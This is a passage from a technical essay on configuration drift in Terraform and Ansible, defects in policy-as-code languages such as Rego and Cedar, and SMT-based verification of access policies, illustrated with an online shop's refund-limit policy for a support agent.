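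Idempotency issues made up 6% of that sample, and 3% of the bugs in high-level files (5 of 148). In the commit counts, they made up at most 2% of the defect-related commits in each of the four Puppet collections. The samples differ, but ACID's dependence on a single word probably accounts for some of the gap.

### How a tool finds drift

To correct drift, a tool has to run the same files repeatedly, which is safe only if they are idempotent. Terraform's comparison depends on a *state file*, as Yang, Guan and colleagues explain in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025). This file lists the resources Terraform manages and their last known settings. Terraform uses the identifiers in the file to query the cloud provider for each resource's current settings, then plans the changes that would restore the declared ones.

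This procedure limits what Terraform can find. A cloud provider has no single list of everything a customer is running. Each service has its own interface, and a program generally needs to know that a resource exists before it can request its settings. If someone creates a server through the web console, its identifier is missing from the state file, so Terraform never queries it. Ansible and Puppet have a similar limitation. If a file declares one user account on a machine, these tools normally leave a second, manually created account unchanged.

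Some commercial products try to find undeclared resources by scanning the whole cloud account. Yang and colleagues point out that this requires constant queries across all regions and resource types, which is costly and delays detection. Deleting everything undeclared would be a poor remedy, since other teams may be running systems in the same account.

Engineers have good reasons to bypass the files. In interviews at a large cloud provider, Yang and colleagues heard of three common situations: making urgent repairs during an incident, trying out performance settings, and turning on extra logging to find a fault. In each case, a click or a single command is quicker than editing a file and deploying it. Drift arises when nobody copies the change back into the files. Neither Yang and colleagues nor the defect studies above measured how common drift is in live systems.

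### An emergency change on a Friday night

Take the online shop again. Its Terraform files let the number of web servers grow from two to at most four:

```
resource "aws_autoscaling_group" "shop" {
  min_size = 2
  max_size = 4
  # other settings
}
```

On a Friday night a sale brings in far more customers than expected, and the site slows down. The engineer on call opens the web console and raises the maximum to 12. To get help with the slow database, she also creates a login for an outside consultant and gives it access to the customer records. By midnight the site is working normally, but she hasn't edited any file.

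On Monday a colleague changes an unrelated label in the Terraform files and requests a plan. Besides the label, it contains this line:

```
~ max_size = 12 -> 4
```

The tilde marks a change to an existing resource. Terraform manages the server group, so it has detected the difference and proposes to restore the declared value. If the colleague overlooks the line and approves the plan, the maximum drops back to four, and the site slows down again at the next rush.

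The plan doesn't show the consultant's login because Terraform didn't create it and has no record of it. The login remains valid until somebody finds it another way, perhaps months after the consultant's work has ended. An auditor who reads only the files would conclude that no outsider has access to the customer records.

A tool that continuously compares and repairs, as Puppet does, would have ended the drift in the first setting sooner. But it might have reversed the emergency change while the site was still overloaded. It would have missed the login just as Terraform did, unless the files listed every permitted login and specified that all others be removed.

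Terraform's own procedure worked correctly throughout. To prevent both problems, the shop would need to routinely review emergency changes the next day. The provider's activity log would help, because it records console changes as well as those made by Terraform.

### Faults in the comparison itself

The code that compares declared and observed state has bugs of its own. In *State Reconciliation Defects in Infrastructure as Code* (2024), Hassan, Salvador and colleagues studied such bugs in Ansible. They use *state reconciliation* to mean the whole process of identifying the machines to manage, querying their state and changing whatever differs from the declaration.

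They searched 53,195 commits and 31,505 issue reports in Ansible's main repository for words such as "bug" and "fix". Two people then read the matches and, after removing duplicates, identified 5,110 reconciliation defects. They sorted these into eight categories:

- **Inventory:** errors in managing the list of machines and services. This was the largest category.
- **State inquiry:** Ansible fails to determine the current state or gets it wrong.
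- **State regulation:** errors while making the changes.
- **Auxiliary:** faults in extensions to Ansible's core.
- **Security:** for example, passwords that end up in logs.
- **Conditional, idempotence and type:** wrong conditions, runs that don't repeat cleanly, and values of the wrong type.

In one inventory defect, Ansible requested a list of Amazon load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, only once, so it could miss some that it was supposed to manage. The repaired code continues from a marker until it has the whole list. In a state inquiry defect, Ansible wrongly concluded that a virtual machine had been permanently deleted. In the misleading report from the table above, an Ansible module read "10 added" in Terraform's output as "0 added" and reported that nothing had changed, so an operator relying on the report would have no reason to look further.

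The total of 5,110 shows that this code needed many repairs over the years, but it isn't a failure rate because nobody counted the successful runs. The definition was also broad, covering everything from finding a machine to setting it up. The two readers often disagreed at first about which defects qualified. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.93 (on a scale where 1 is perfect) after the more experienced reader explained the criteria to the other, so their later judgments were hardly independent.

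Hassan and colleagues then used the categories to look for new bugs. They had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, write Ansible files aimed at each category, then ran the files and examined the crashes. They found nine previously unknown defects. Ansible's developers accepted seven as valid and had fixed four by publication. The method depends on a crash, so it would miss a comparison that silently returns the wrong answer.

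### Repairing drift automatically

Terraform repairs drift by changing the system back to match the file. After an emergency change, the team often needs to update the file to match the system instead. Yang and colleagues built an AI agent, NSync, to write that update. Every change to a cloud system goes through the provider's programming interface, whether it comes from the console, a script or Terraform, and the provider logs these calls. NSync reads the log, so it can also find resources that are missing from Terraform's state file.

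The agent first discards calls that only read information. A language model labels each remaining call as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something. Fixed rules then reduce the list to its lasting effects. For example, if an engineer attached a disk and later detached it, the two calls cancel out. Finally, the agent edits the Terraform files, uses read-only commands to compare the result with the live system, and revises its edit until no difference remains.

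The researchers created 372 cases of drift in five public Terraform projects with between 47 and 1,930 resources, mostly based on Amazon's instructions for routine maintenance. They deployed each change from a separate copy of the project and gave the agent the old files and the log. An edit counted as correct if Terraform then had nothing left to change, apart from adding the new resources to its records.

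| | NSync | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the first attempt | 80% | 49% |
| At least one of three attempts correct | 97% | 71% |

Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and current models would probably do better. The ordinary agent had general tools for editing files and running commands, and relied heavily on Terraform's plans, which propose to undo changes made outside Terraform. The agent sometimes accepted this and concluded that applying the old file would fix the drift. NSync avoids this with a shorter report that lists only what has drifted and where it belongs in the files. In one of the projects, removing that report cut NSync's three-attempt success rate from 98% to 60%.

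The 80% figure is closer to what a team could expect than the headline 97%. The researchers knew the right answer, so they could pick out the correct attempt, but a team with three different edits would have to work out which one was right. The cases may also be easier than real drift, because the researchers made every change with Terraform, so each had a clean Terraform description. Changes made by engineers under pressure might be messier.

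NSync also treats every outside change as one to keep. Yang and colleagues leave separating wanted changes from unwanted ones to future work. In the shop's case, the agent would correctly raise the maximum to 12 servers, but it would also add the consultant's login to the files. A reviewer could reject that edit if they knew the access was meant to be temporary, but the log, which shows who created the login and when, may not record why. The same problem would arise with the manager who raised the agent's refund limit to 300 dollars for the holidays. If a repair tool copied that temporary limit into the policy file, it would become the official limit, and later comparisons would find no drift.

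## Policy-as-code files and the traps in policy languages

Researchers have read thousands of repairs to infrastructure code, but work on policy files has barely begun. Two studies from 2026 count policy files in public repositories and describe their purposes without classifying their defects. The documentation of the policy languages provides better evidence, since it specifies what an engine does with a missing value or a negated condition. These rules can make a prohibition that looks correct never apply. In the online shop's refund policy, for example, a request that gives no amount gets past the limit.

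### Policy files in public repositories

Opdebeeck and colleagues chose nine tools that at least five sources mentioned, searched GitHub for their files in April 2025, and found 105,436 candidates. They removed copied repositories, checked automatically that each file contained a policy, and dropped repositories with below-median activity and files with "test" or "example" in their path. This left 10,560 files in 499 repositories. A reviewer manually checked 2,890 files that had passed the automatic check and found only 27 without a policy.

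Two of these choices matter for agent permissions. The researchers left out tools that handle only access decisions, such as Cedar. For several tools, they also discarded files that the official parser rejected, so the collection under-represents policies with syntax errors.

Most of the 2,251 classified policy descriptions concern cloud systems. About 40% cover cloud resources, 25% containers and virtual machines, and 11% security matters such as password rules. Another 1,706 descriptions, such as "check", were too vague to classify. The policy most similar to the refund limit caps a development team's cloud bill at 100 dollars a month, and it is the only one in its category.

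The researchers also looked at how 70 of the repositories enforce their policies. About a third do so when somebody deploys an application to Kubernetes, and a fifth check every code change automatically. Another fifth enforce policies while the system runs, which is also how agent permissions work. In 23%, a person has to start the check or build it into something else. Four repositories showed no sign of enforcing their policies.

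*An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foalem, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) examined 399 repositories and found Cedar in 4% of them. The largest group of repositories, at 37%, was documentation, tutorials and demonstrations. Only 17% were infrastructure projects and 12% were applications. A defect count based on public policy files would therefore partly measure mistakes in teaching material, which do no direct harm, although readers may copy them.

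Foalem and colleagues classed 65% of a sample of 373 files as security policies, far above the 11% that Opdebeeck and colleagues found. Much of the gap probably comes from how the two studies defined their categories. Opdebeeck and colleagues sorted policies by what they govern, so a ban on privileged containers counts as virtualisation. Foalem and colleagues sorted them by purpose, using labels that a small OpenAI model proposed and two researchers reviewed.

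### How often policies change, and why

In the median repository, 2.5% of commits after the first policy file appeared changed a policy, and a quarter of the developers made those changes. Opdebeeck and colleagues conclude that policies need little maintenance, but the figures could also mean that rules had gone out of date and nobody had noticed.

Policy changes also tend to be part of larger commits. The commits changed a median of about 8 lines in policy files and 148 lines in other files, so a reviewer could easily miss the lines that set permissions.

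The researchers read 363 of the 6,103 commits to find out why policies change. A commit could have more than one reason, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Reason for the change | Share | Commits (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Refactoring, with no change in behaviour | 30.9% | 112 |
| Stricter policy | 21.2% | 77 |
| Bug fix | 17.4% | 63 |
| Documentation or metadata | 16.3% | 59 |
| More relaxed policy | 16.3% | 59 |
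| Tool versions and build settings | 8.3% | 30 |
| Performance | 0.6% | 2 |

Opdebeeck and colleagues report that policies become stricter more often than they become looser, with 77 commits in the first group and 59 in the second. If both directions were equally common, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven, so the difference is only weak evidence that people who write policies tend to start out too permissive.

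The share of bug fixes is close to the 16.8% for the newer infrastructure tools, but the similarity means little because people classified these changes by reading them, whereas a program classified the changes for the infrastructure tools. The bug-fix label also covers everything from syntax errors to wrong decisions. At most about ten of the 63 fixes were also labeled as making a rule stricter or looser, so for most of them we don't know whether the faulty rule allowed too much.

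### Whether the infrastructure findings carry over

Opdebeeck and colleagues caution that findings about infrastructure code are "not directly applicable" to policy code, which governs much besides infrastructure. Neither of the two studies offers or cites a taxonomy of defects in policy code. Their own taxonomies, with twelve and five categories, classify policies by purpose. The closest earlier work they mention catalogues the built-in checks of two security scanners for Terraform.

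Some kinds of infrastructure defect probably carry over to policy files. A wrong number in a refund limit, for example, is much like a wrong port in a server's settings. Idempotency defects mostly don't carry over, because a policy that only returns a decision changes nothing, however often the engine evaluates it. None of the eight infrastructure categories is specifically for a prohibition that stops working because of an evaluation error.

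The closest thing to a defect count for access rules in real use comes from firewalls, which filter network traffic. In *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004), Wool checked 37 corporate rule sets for known mistakes and found that poor configuration was common. He measured complexity by adding the number of rules, network objects (named machines and groups of machines) and pairs of network interfaces. A firewall with 100 rules, 200 objects and four interfaces, which form six pairs, scores 306. The more complex rule sets had more errors. His larger follow-up, *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (2010), covered two vendors and found the same correlation, but did not confirm an earlier sign that newer firewall software came with fewer errors.

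A long rule set has more places for a mistake, so we should expect some correlation between length and errors. Firewalls also usually apply the first matching rule, so rule order can cause errors in them but not in Cedar. Policy files in public repositories are mostly short, with a median of 45 non-empty lines, but the refund policy is even shorter and still has a gap.

### A refund request without an amount

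In Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, the shop's refund rules could look like this:

```
package shop

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "refund"
    not deny
}

deny if {
    input.action == "refund"
    input.amount > 100
}
```

This gives the right answer for $40 and $250. Now suppose the refund tool pays back the whole order when a call omits the amount, and the agent makes such a call for a $900 order.

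1. The request has no amount, so `input.amount` is *undefined*, Rego's term for an expression without a value.
2. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, an expression that refers to an undefined value is undefined too, even a comparison such as `!=`. So `input.amount > 100` is undefined, and `deny` has no value either.
3. `not deny` holds, because `deny` isn't true.
4. The engine returns "allow", and the customer gets 900 dollars.

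The line `default allow := false` doesn't help, since it applies only when no rule gives `allow` a value. The shop can close the hole by replacing both rules with one that lists everything a permitted refund must have:

```
allow if {
    input.action == "refund"
    is_number(input.amount)
    input.amount <= 100
}
```

If there is no amount, this rule is undefined and the default refuses the request. The `is_number` line also rejects an amount that is text or null.

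An error message can stop a prohibition from working. In an example from Open Policy Agent, a rule denies users from unapproved locations and uses the function `sprintf` to insert the user's name into its message. If the request has no user name, the rule produces no denial, even though the decision doesn't depend on the name. A shop's rule for refusing orders could fail the same way if its message includes the customer's name and somebody orders as a guest. Open Policy Agent recommends a newer way of building messages, which inserts the text "<undefined>" when a value is missing and lets evaluation of the rule continue.

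Checking policies against a schema catches some of these mistakes earlier. Kosli, a vendor whose customers write Rego policies, compiles each policy against a schema of its input and rejects any policy that reads a field the input can't have. The check doesn't help with optional fields, and part of Kosli's schema leaves the fields untyped, so the compiler can't check them.

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi compare policy languages partly by how policies behave under "enlarged requests", which contain additional information. The original refund policy does badly on this test because adding "amount: 250" to the request turns an approval into a refusal, so a caller can gain permission by leaving the amount out. An agent normally fills in the arguments of its own tool calls, so someone who can influence the agent through a message may also be able to influence which arguments are missing.

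### Rules that raise errors in Cedar

In Cedar, reading a missing attribute raises an error. Cutler and colleagues considered using a null value instead but rejected it, calling null a "billion dollar mistake". The engine still has to return a decision when a rule fails. The developers debated other modes, but according to a comment in Cedar's source code, the only one available is to skip the rule and decide as if it did not exist.

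Skipping a permit can only make the engine allow less, but skipping a forbid can only make it allow more. If the amount is missing, the shop's forbid on `context.amount > 100` raises an error and the engine skips it. The permit for refunds still matches, so the engine allows the 900-dollar refund here too.

*Cedar: Avoiding the cracks* (2023), a practitioner's blog post from One Cloud Please, describes a similar case. A policy lets everyone connect to any endpoint but forbids connections to the administrators' endpoint unless `context.viaAdminNetwork` is true. When a connection comes from outside the admin network, the application omits this key instead of setting it to false. The prohibition then fails with an error on the connections it was meant to block, and the engine returns "allow". The engine lists the error in its diagnostics, but somebody has to check them to find it.

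The shop can repair its rule by testing whether the amount is present:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
unless { context has amount && context.amount <= 100 };
```

If there is no amount, `context has amount` is false. Cedar then doesn't evaluate the second half, the exception doesn't apply, and the engine refuses the refund.

The shop could instead put the limit in the permit, with the condition `context.amount <= 100`. If the condition raised an error, the permit would not apply, and the engine would deny the refund by default unless a broader permit also covered it. This version also refuses an amount that arrives as text, whereas the forbid above would raise an error and the engine would skip it.

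The blog post's correction adds the same kind of test, but as printed it also drops the limits on action and resource. Anyone who copied it would block every action from outside the administrators' network, including connections to ordinary endpoints.

A schema prevents most of these errors if it describes the requests accurately. For agent tools, AWS generates the schema from the tools' descriptions. If the schema marks `amount` as optional, Cedar's validator rejects any rule that reads `amount` without first checking that it is present. If the schema marks it as required, the validator accepts the original `context.amount > 100`, but its guarantee holds only for requests that include `amount`, so the harness still has to check that they do.

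The harness can also refuse any request for which Cedar reports an error, as One Cloud Please suggests. But one faulty rule could then stop every refund, and blank fields in policy data have already caused outages at large cloud providers.

Some errors stay hidden until an emergency. In another example from the post, a rule permits logins from the primary site, or from anywhere by an emergency account, but the attribute for that account is misspelt. On a normal day the first half of the condition is true, so Cedar never evaluates the second half and every test passes. When the primary site goes down, the engine reaches the misspelt attribute, raises an error and locks out the emergency account. A schema would have exposed the mistake when the author wrote the rule. Cedar's security documentation makes users responsible for writing correct policies, even with the validator's help.

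### Negation

Opdebeeck and colleagues illustrate a "stricter policy" change with a security scanner's rule for Linux machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The rule is supposed to report machines that accept password logins. It originally had this condition:

```
not vm.ssh_password_enabled == false
```

The double negative works. The rule reports a machine unless somebody has explicitly turned SSH passwords off, and it also catches machines where the setting is missing. The change added a second condition:

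```
not vm.linux_config.disable_password_authentication == false
```

This setting has a negation in its name, so "false" means that password logins stay on. For machines that meet the first condition, the printed rule gives these results:

| `disable_password_authentication` | Password logins | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | Off | Reported | Reported |
| missing | Not specified | Reported | Reported |
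| false | On | Reported | Not reported |

As printed, the change makes the policy looser. Rego joins the conditions inside a rule with AND, so an extra condition can only reduce the number of reports. The changed rule misses machines whose owners explicitly left passwords on. Another rule in the same file might still catch them, because Rego joins separate rules of the same name with OR.

The author could have made the policy stricter in the same way, by adding a second rule with the condition `not vm.linux_config.disable_password_authentication == true`. That rule would report every machine on which password authentication isn't explicitly disabled. Experienced researchers misread this commit when they labelled it, so a reviewer in a hurry could misread such a line too, and the counts of stricter and looser changes may include other misreadings.

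Negation also causes trouble in rules about lists. Open Policy Agent describes a common mistake in a policy that no application may be called "bitcoin-miner":

```
no_bitcoin_miners if {
    some app in apps
    app.name != "bitcoin-miner"
}
```

The rule is true as soon as *some* application has a different name. If a server runs a bitcoin miner and a web shop, the web shop makes the rule true even though the miner is running. Replacing `some` with `every` and putting the comparison in its body makes the rule true only when no application is a bitcoin miner, which matches the rule's name.

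But `every` has its own trap, because it is true for an empty list. Suppose the shop allows refunds above 100 dollars if every approval comes from a manager. A refund with no approvals meets this condition, so the rule must also require at least one approval.

Operator precedence can cause mistakes in Cedar policies. One condition in the One Cloud Please post reads, slightly paraphrased, "if the user is the owner then true else false && the resource is not restricted". It is meant to give owners access only to unrestricted resources, but Cedar treats the restriction check as part of the "else" branch, so owners can access restricted resources too. Parentheses around the "if" expression fix this.

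### Rules that miss a field

A rule can be logically sound and still look in too few places. The registry policy for Kubernetes from Opdebeeck and colleagues checks the images in the list `spec.containers`. Kubernetes has a separate list, `initContainers`, for containers that run before the main ones start, and a third for temporary debugging containers. An untrusted image in either of those lists passes the check. The author could first collect all three:

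```
all_containers contains c if {
    some field in ["containers", "initContainers", "ephemeralContainers"]
    some c in input.request.object.spec[field]
}
```

The prohibition then goes through `all_containers`. Undefined values are useful here because an absent list adds nothing. If a later version of Kubernetes introduces a fourth list, though, somebody will have to add it to `all_containers`.

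An example rule from Foalem and colleagues has a similar gap. It requires an `Env` label on every Amazon server in a Terraform plan, but it only checks resources of the type `aws_instance`. The online shop's web servers belong to an autoscaling group, so the plan lists the group but not the individual servers, and the rule never checks them. The rule can also reject changes it should allow. When somebody deletes a server, the plan contains no future settings for it, so the label is undefined. `not` turns that into a match, and the rule rejects the deletion because the label is missing.

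With agent tools, the overlooked fields are likely to be arguments. If the shop's refund tool accepts `amount` for the goods and `shipping_amount` for postage, a limit on `amount` leaves `shipping_amount` unlimited. Validators won't catch this because the schema doesn't link the two fields, so the policy author has to know how the tool works.

### Comparing the languages

In 2024 AWS, which develops Cedar, commissioned the security company Trail of Bits to compare Cedar, Rego and OpenFGA. OpenFGA decides from stored relationships, such as "this user is an editor of that document". According to the forum post *Comparative Assessment via Threat Model*, Trail of Bits modelled a generic system that uses a policy language, listed threats to it, and assessed how well each language countered them. This was an analysis on paper. The security company Doyensec later turned it into a suite of 27 automated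 tests, which Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines* describes. These are the tests closest to the traps above:

| Test | Rego | Cedar | OpenFGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions still apply after a run-time error | Fail | Fail (predicted) | Pass |
| Undefined values don't affect decisions | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Negating an undefined value is safe | Fail | Pass | Pass |
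| The policy always gives an explicit answer | Fail | Pass (predicted) | Pass (predicted) |
| Number overflows and missing entities cause validation errors | Pass | Fail | Not applicable |
| The engine detects errors in double negation | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The results on missing values agree with the documentation of both languages. In the first row, Cedar is predicted to fail because it skips the forbid rule. Cedar passes the second row, but a missing attribute causes a run-time error in Cedar, so a Cedar author who reads only that row would be wrongly reassured.

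Rego failed 18 tests across the whole suite and Cedar failed four, counting predicted results, but these totals are a poor basis for choosing a language. Several of Rego's failures involve features that the other languages lack, such as network calls from inside a policy. Teleport, which paid for the work and has its own engine in the comparison, advises against using the suite to rank languages. At least one result also looks unreliable, because Rego failed a speed test with 1,000 sets but passed it with 10,000 and 100,000.

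All three languages passed the test on double negation, but no engine would reject the Azure rule, because it is valid Rego with the wrong meaning. Finding such a mistake requires running the rule on a machine that has passwords turned on and checking whether it reports a violation. The refund limit can be tested similarly, by sending a request that the engine must refuse, then resending it with each field left out in turn. An SMT solver can search for such requests automatically if somebody first writes down what the policy must never allow.

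## Proving properties of access policies: Amazon's Zelkova and Cedar

An SMT solver can check whether a property of an access policy holds for every request the schema allows, including those nobody thought to test, whereas a test checks the decision on only one request. Amazon has used solvers to check its customers' cloud permissions since at least 2018, and it later designed the Cedar policy language so that solvers could analyze its policies. The proofs are reliable about the logic of the rules, but they depend on assumptions about the surrounding system that people have to check in other ways.

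### From a policy to a formula

To analyse a policy, a program first translates it into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, did this for the permission language of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Like Cedar, that language uses default deny and deny-overrides, so the formula has this form:

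allowed = (permit₁ ∨ permit₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(forbid₁ ∨ forbid₂ ∨ …)

Here ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". If p is the principal, a the action and m the amount, the online shop's refund policy becomes

O = (p = support) ∧ (a = readOrder ∨ a = refund) ∧ ¬(a = refund ∧ m > 100)

The resource doesn't appear because all three rules accept any resource.

To check whether policy A permits any request that policy B refuses, we give the solver the formula A ∧ ¬B. Roughly, the solver tries to assign true or false to each comparison so that the whole formula is true, then checks whether any numbers and strings fit that assignment. If some do, they describe a request that A permits and B refuses. If no assignment has values that fit, B permits everything A permits. This is a proof because the solver has ruled out all possible values without trying them one by one.

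### A weakened refund limit

Suppose the shop decides to raise its limit to 200 dollars for goods that arrive damaged. The refund tool already sends a reason with each request, so a developer edits the forbid rule:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 100 && context.reason != "damaged" };
```

The edit exempts damaged goods from the old limit but never sets the new one. Assume the schema requires both an amount and a reason, so that no rule raises an error. With d for the reason, the support agent's permit sets are

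Old = {read any order} ∪ {refund with m ≤ 100}

New = {read any order} ∪ {refund with m ≤ 100 or d = "damaged"}

and the differences between them are

New \ Old = {refund with m > 100 and d = "damaged"}

Old \ New = ∅

The solver works on the formulas, not on lists of requests. For New ∧ ¬Old it could return this counterexample:

| Principal | Action | Resource | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
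| support | refund | order 1182 | 101 | damaged |

For Old ∧ ¬New it finds nothing, so the new policy is strictly more permissive.

The developer might look at this counterexample and approve the change, because the shop does want to allow a refund of 101 dollars for damaged goods. The solver could equally have returned any amount up to about 9.2 quintillion, the largest number Cedar can represent. To check the intention itself, somebody has to write it down, and another policy will do:

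```
permit (principal == Agent::"support", action == Action::"readOrder", resource);

permit (principal == Agent::"support", action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 100 ||
       (context.reason == "damaged" && context.amount <= 200) };
```

If we check whether the edited policy permits anything this one refuses, every counterexample is a refund above 200 dollars, which makes the mistake obvious. In an example this small, the shop could just deploy the second policy. The method is more useful when a short statement of intent has to hold across hundreds of rules written by different authors.

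### Listing every change

In *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*, Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005) wanted to help organisations that had never written such statements. Their tool, Margrave, compares two versions of a policy and lists every combination of attributes for which the decision changes. They call this *change-impact analysis*.

In the main example used for Margrave, a university lets faculty assign grades and students receive final ones. An edit adds teaching assistants and carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight combinations that the new version permits and the old one didn't, and four of them involve final grades. An attentive administrator would notice the mistake, since teaching assistants should only handle internal grades. After the correction, the list contains only combinations involving teaching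 assistants and internal grades.

For the shop's edit, such a list would have one entry: refunds over 100 dollars for damaged goods. The missing upper limit is easier to notice in that entry than in a single refund of 101 dollars. But Margrave stores policies as graphs of yes-or-no questions and doesn't reason about numbers, so someone would have to specify that an amount over 200 is also over 100.

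Fisler and colleagues also ran Margrave on the policy of Continue, a program that had managed several academic conferences. Comparing two versions of the policy took two milliseconds. They checked twelve properties and found violations, some caused by their own modelling and others apparently by real bugs.

### Zelkova

Zelkova, the tool that Backes and colleagues built, brought this kind of analysis to AWS customers. Some customers had been searching their policies for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard in place of a user's name. A text search can miss differences in meaning. In one example, two policies for a message queue both appear to accept messages from a single source, but one has the prefix `ForAllValues:` on its condition. That condition also holds for a request that names no source, so anyone can send messages. Zelkova correctly marks only that policy as public.

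Customers ask whether a particular user can read a file, whether a stranger can write to it, and whether people who need access have it. They can state a requirement as a policy, as the shop did above. For example, a university that wants its files read only from its own network can write a policy that allows reads from that network and all other actions from anywhere. Zelkova then checks that the real policy permits nothing more.

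AWS also supplies built-in checks, chiefly for public access, so that customers don't have to write their own. It therefore had to define "public" without knowing whom each customer trusts. According to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024), the check extracts the accounts, networks and users listed in a policy, and classifies the policy as public if anyone else gets access. Network addresses complicate this because one office network can contain thousands of addresses, and counting each as a separate trusted party could make a private policy look public. AWS's storage console shows the result next to each bucket. SoS-VO's *Semantic Analysis of AWS Access Control*, a talk abstract, identifies Zelkova as the basis of Block Public Access, which stops customers from accidentally opening their buckets to everyone.

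In 2018, AWS services called Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day, and it answered 99% of a million sampled questions within 160 milliseconds. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports that by 2026 they called it a billion times a day. Stedi, a company outside Amazon, has built something similar. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes using a solver on AWS policies to show that Stedi's employees can't reach customers' data.

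These figures measure use, and there is much less evidence of what the checks found. Amazon's security team scans all the company's own accounts, and its tool automatically opens a ticket for each violation and closes it once the owner fixes the policy. Amazon should therefore have a good count of misconfigurations, but Backes and colleagues don't give one. We also can't tell from their paper how common dangerous policies were or how many incidents the checks prevented.

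### Policies that interact

Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, but AWS often evaluates several to decide whether to grant a request. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a role in account 111 requests to read a bucket in account 222. The bucket's policy trusts account 111 as a whole, and the administrator of account 111 has allowed the role to read the bucket, so AWS grants the request. An analysis of the bucket's policy alone would wrongly report that the role has no access, because that policy doesn't mention the role. Analysing a single policy can also wrongly show that a role has access, when that policy allows the role but another explicitly denies it.

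Barnett and colleagues therefore modelled how the engine combines policies. Their model agreed with the production engine on all of the about 1,500 combinations of policy types and outcomes they tested. They also wrote a third program from AWS's public documentation, and it missed two edge cases. Customers who relied on the documentation could have made the same mistakes. AWS has since corrected the documentation.

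One team at Amazon uses the model before changing policies that limit whole groups of accounts. The team checks that a proposed change doesn't grant access that should stay forbidden or block permissions the company's applications need. The second check guards against outages caused by overly strict rules, which checking only for forbidden access would not catch.

### How AWS checks Cedar

Zelkova was built for a policy language that already existed. Its analysis is *sound*, which means that if it reports that a property holds, the property holds for every request. It isn't *complete*, so it can report a violation that could never occur. AWS kept the Cedar language small enough for its analysis to be both sound and complete. For example, Cedar has no general loops and can multiply a number only by a constant.

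This design includes the schema validator because the translation into formulas works only for policies without type errors. The validator checks each rule separately for every allowed combination of action, principal type and resource type. In the shop, a request to read an order has no amount. When the validator checks a rule for that action, it determines that the refund limit doesn't apply, so it ignores `context.amount` and raises no false alarm.

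An error in the engine itself would undermine any analysis of the policies. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe how AWS guards against this. Developers first wrote a model of the engine and validator in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The model has 1,673 lines, against 15,693 for the production code. Besides the rules for combining permits and forbids, they proved three further properties:

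- A policy that passes the validator never causes a type error on a request that conforms to the schema.
- The engine can skip rules that don't concern a request without changing its decision.
- Every function finishes.

These proofs are about the Lean model, but customers run a separate version written in Rust, which more developers know and which has better libraries. To check that the two versions agree, AWS uses *differential testing*. Every day, a program generates millions of random policies, data sets and requests, gives them to both versions and reports any disagreement. Other tests check the Rust code directly, including the parser, which has no Lean model.

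| Method | Bugs found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the model | 4 | The validator could run forever |
| Comparing decisions | 6 | The Rust code accepted a number format in network addresses that the model refused |
| Comparing validators | 4 | The Rust validator rejected some valid policies |
| Writing a policy out and reading it back | 8 | The output sometimes lacked parentheses around a negation |
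| Running policies that had passed the validator | 3 | The validator misjudged some tests for whether an attribute is present |

When the two versions disagree, either one may be wrong. In one case the error was in the model, which rejected a valid network address. In another, the two versions measured the length of a text differently, and the developers dropped the feature because they expected it to confuse users.

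Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the random tests missed. The most worrying was a wrong implementation of `in`, the operator that decides whether a user belongs to a group, which AWS fixed before it released the code. The tests had never generated an input that triggered the bug. Random policies are often too simple. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions from one generator were just "true" or "false".

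### Analysis tools for Cedar in 2026

The translation from policies to formulas can also have bugs. In 2024, Cutler and colleagues had a proof on paper that it was correct. Torlak has since replaced it with a computer-checked proof that covers the whole language, and the work exposed subtle errors in the translation. The proofs took 505 hours, compared with 158 for the code. With these in place, Torlak built and verified five analyses in one working day: whether a policy allows everything, whether it refuses everything, whether two policies are equivalent, whether they have no allowed request in common, and whether the second allows everything the first allows. AWS runs a Rust version in production and tests it daily against the Lean original.

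Torlak also tried a demonstration tool on the eight example applications that Cedar's developers publish. In three of them it found problems, all of which were rules that were redundant or had no effect because of another rule. So even Cedar's own developers overlook such rules, but Torlak doesn't report that any of them gave somebody the wrong access.

Cedar users can now run these checks themselves with an open-source toolkit that AWS released in June 2025 and describes in *Introducing Cedar Analysis*. It classifies a new policy set as equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable, and finds permits that can never take effect. In AWS's example, a photo-sharing site has one long rule that lets owners see all their photos and everyone see public ones. A developer splits it into two permits and a forbid that blocks private photos. The tool reports that the new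 version, which looks equivalent, is less permissive, because the forbid also blocks owners from seeing their own private photos. Moving the restriction on private photos from the forbid into the second permit fixes this, and the tool then confirms that the versions are equivalent.

Cedar (2025) followed in November with a Rust library that returns concrete counterexamples. Cedar's standard command-line program now includes the analysis as the `symcc` command. A team could run `symcc` on every proposed policy change, just as it runs tests.

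### What a proof does not cover

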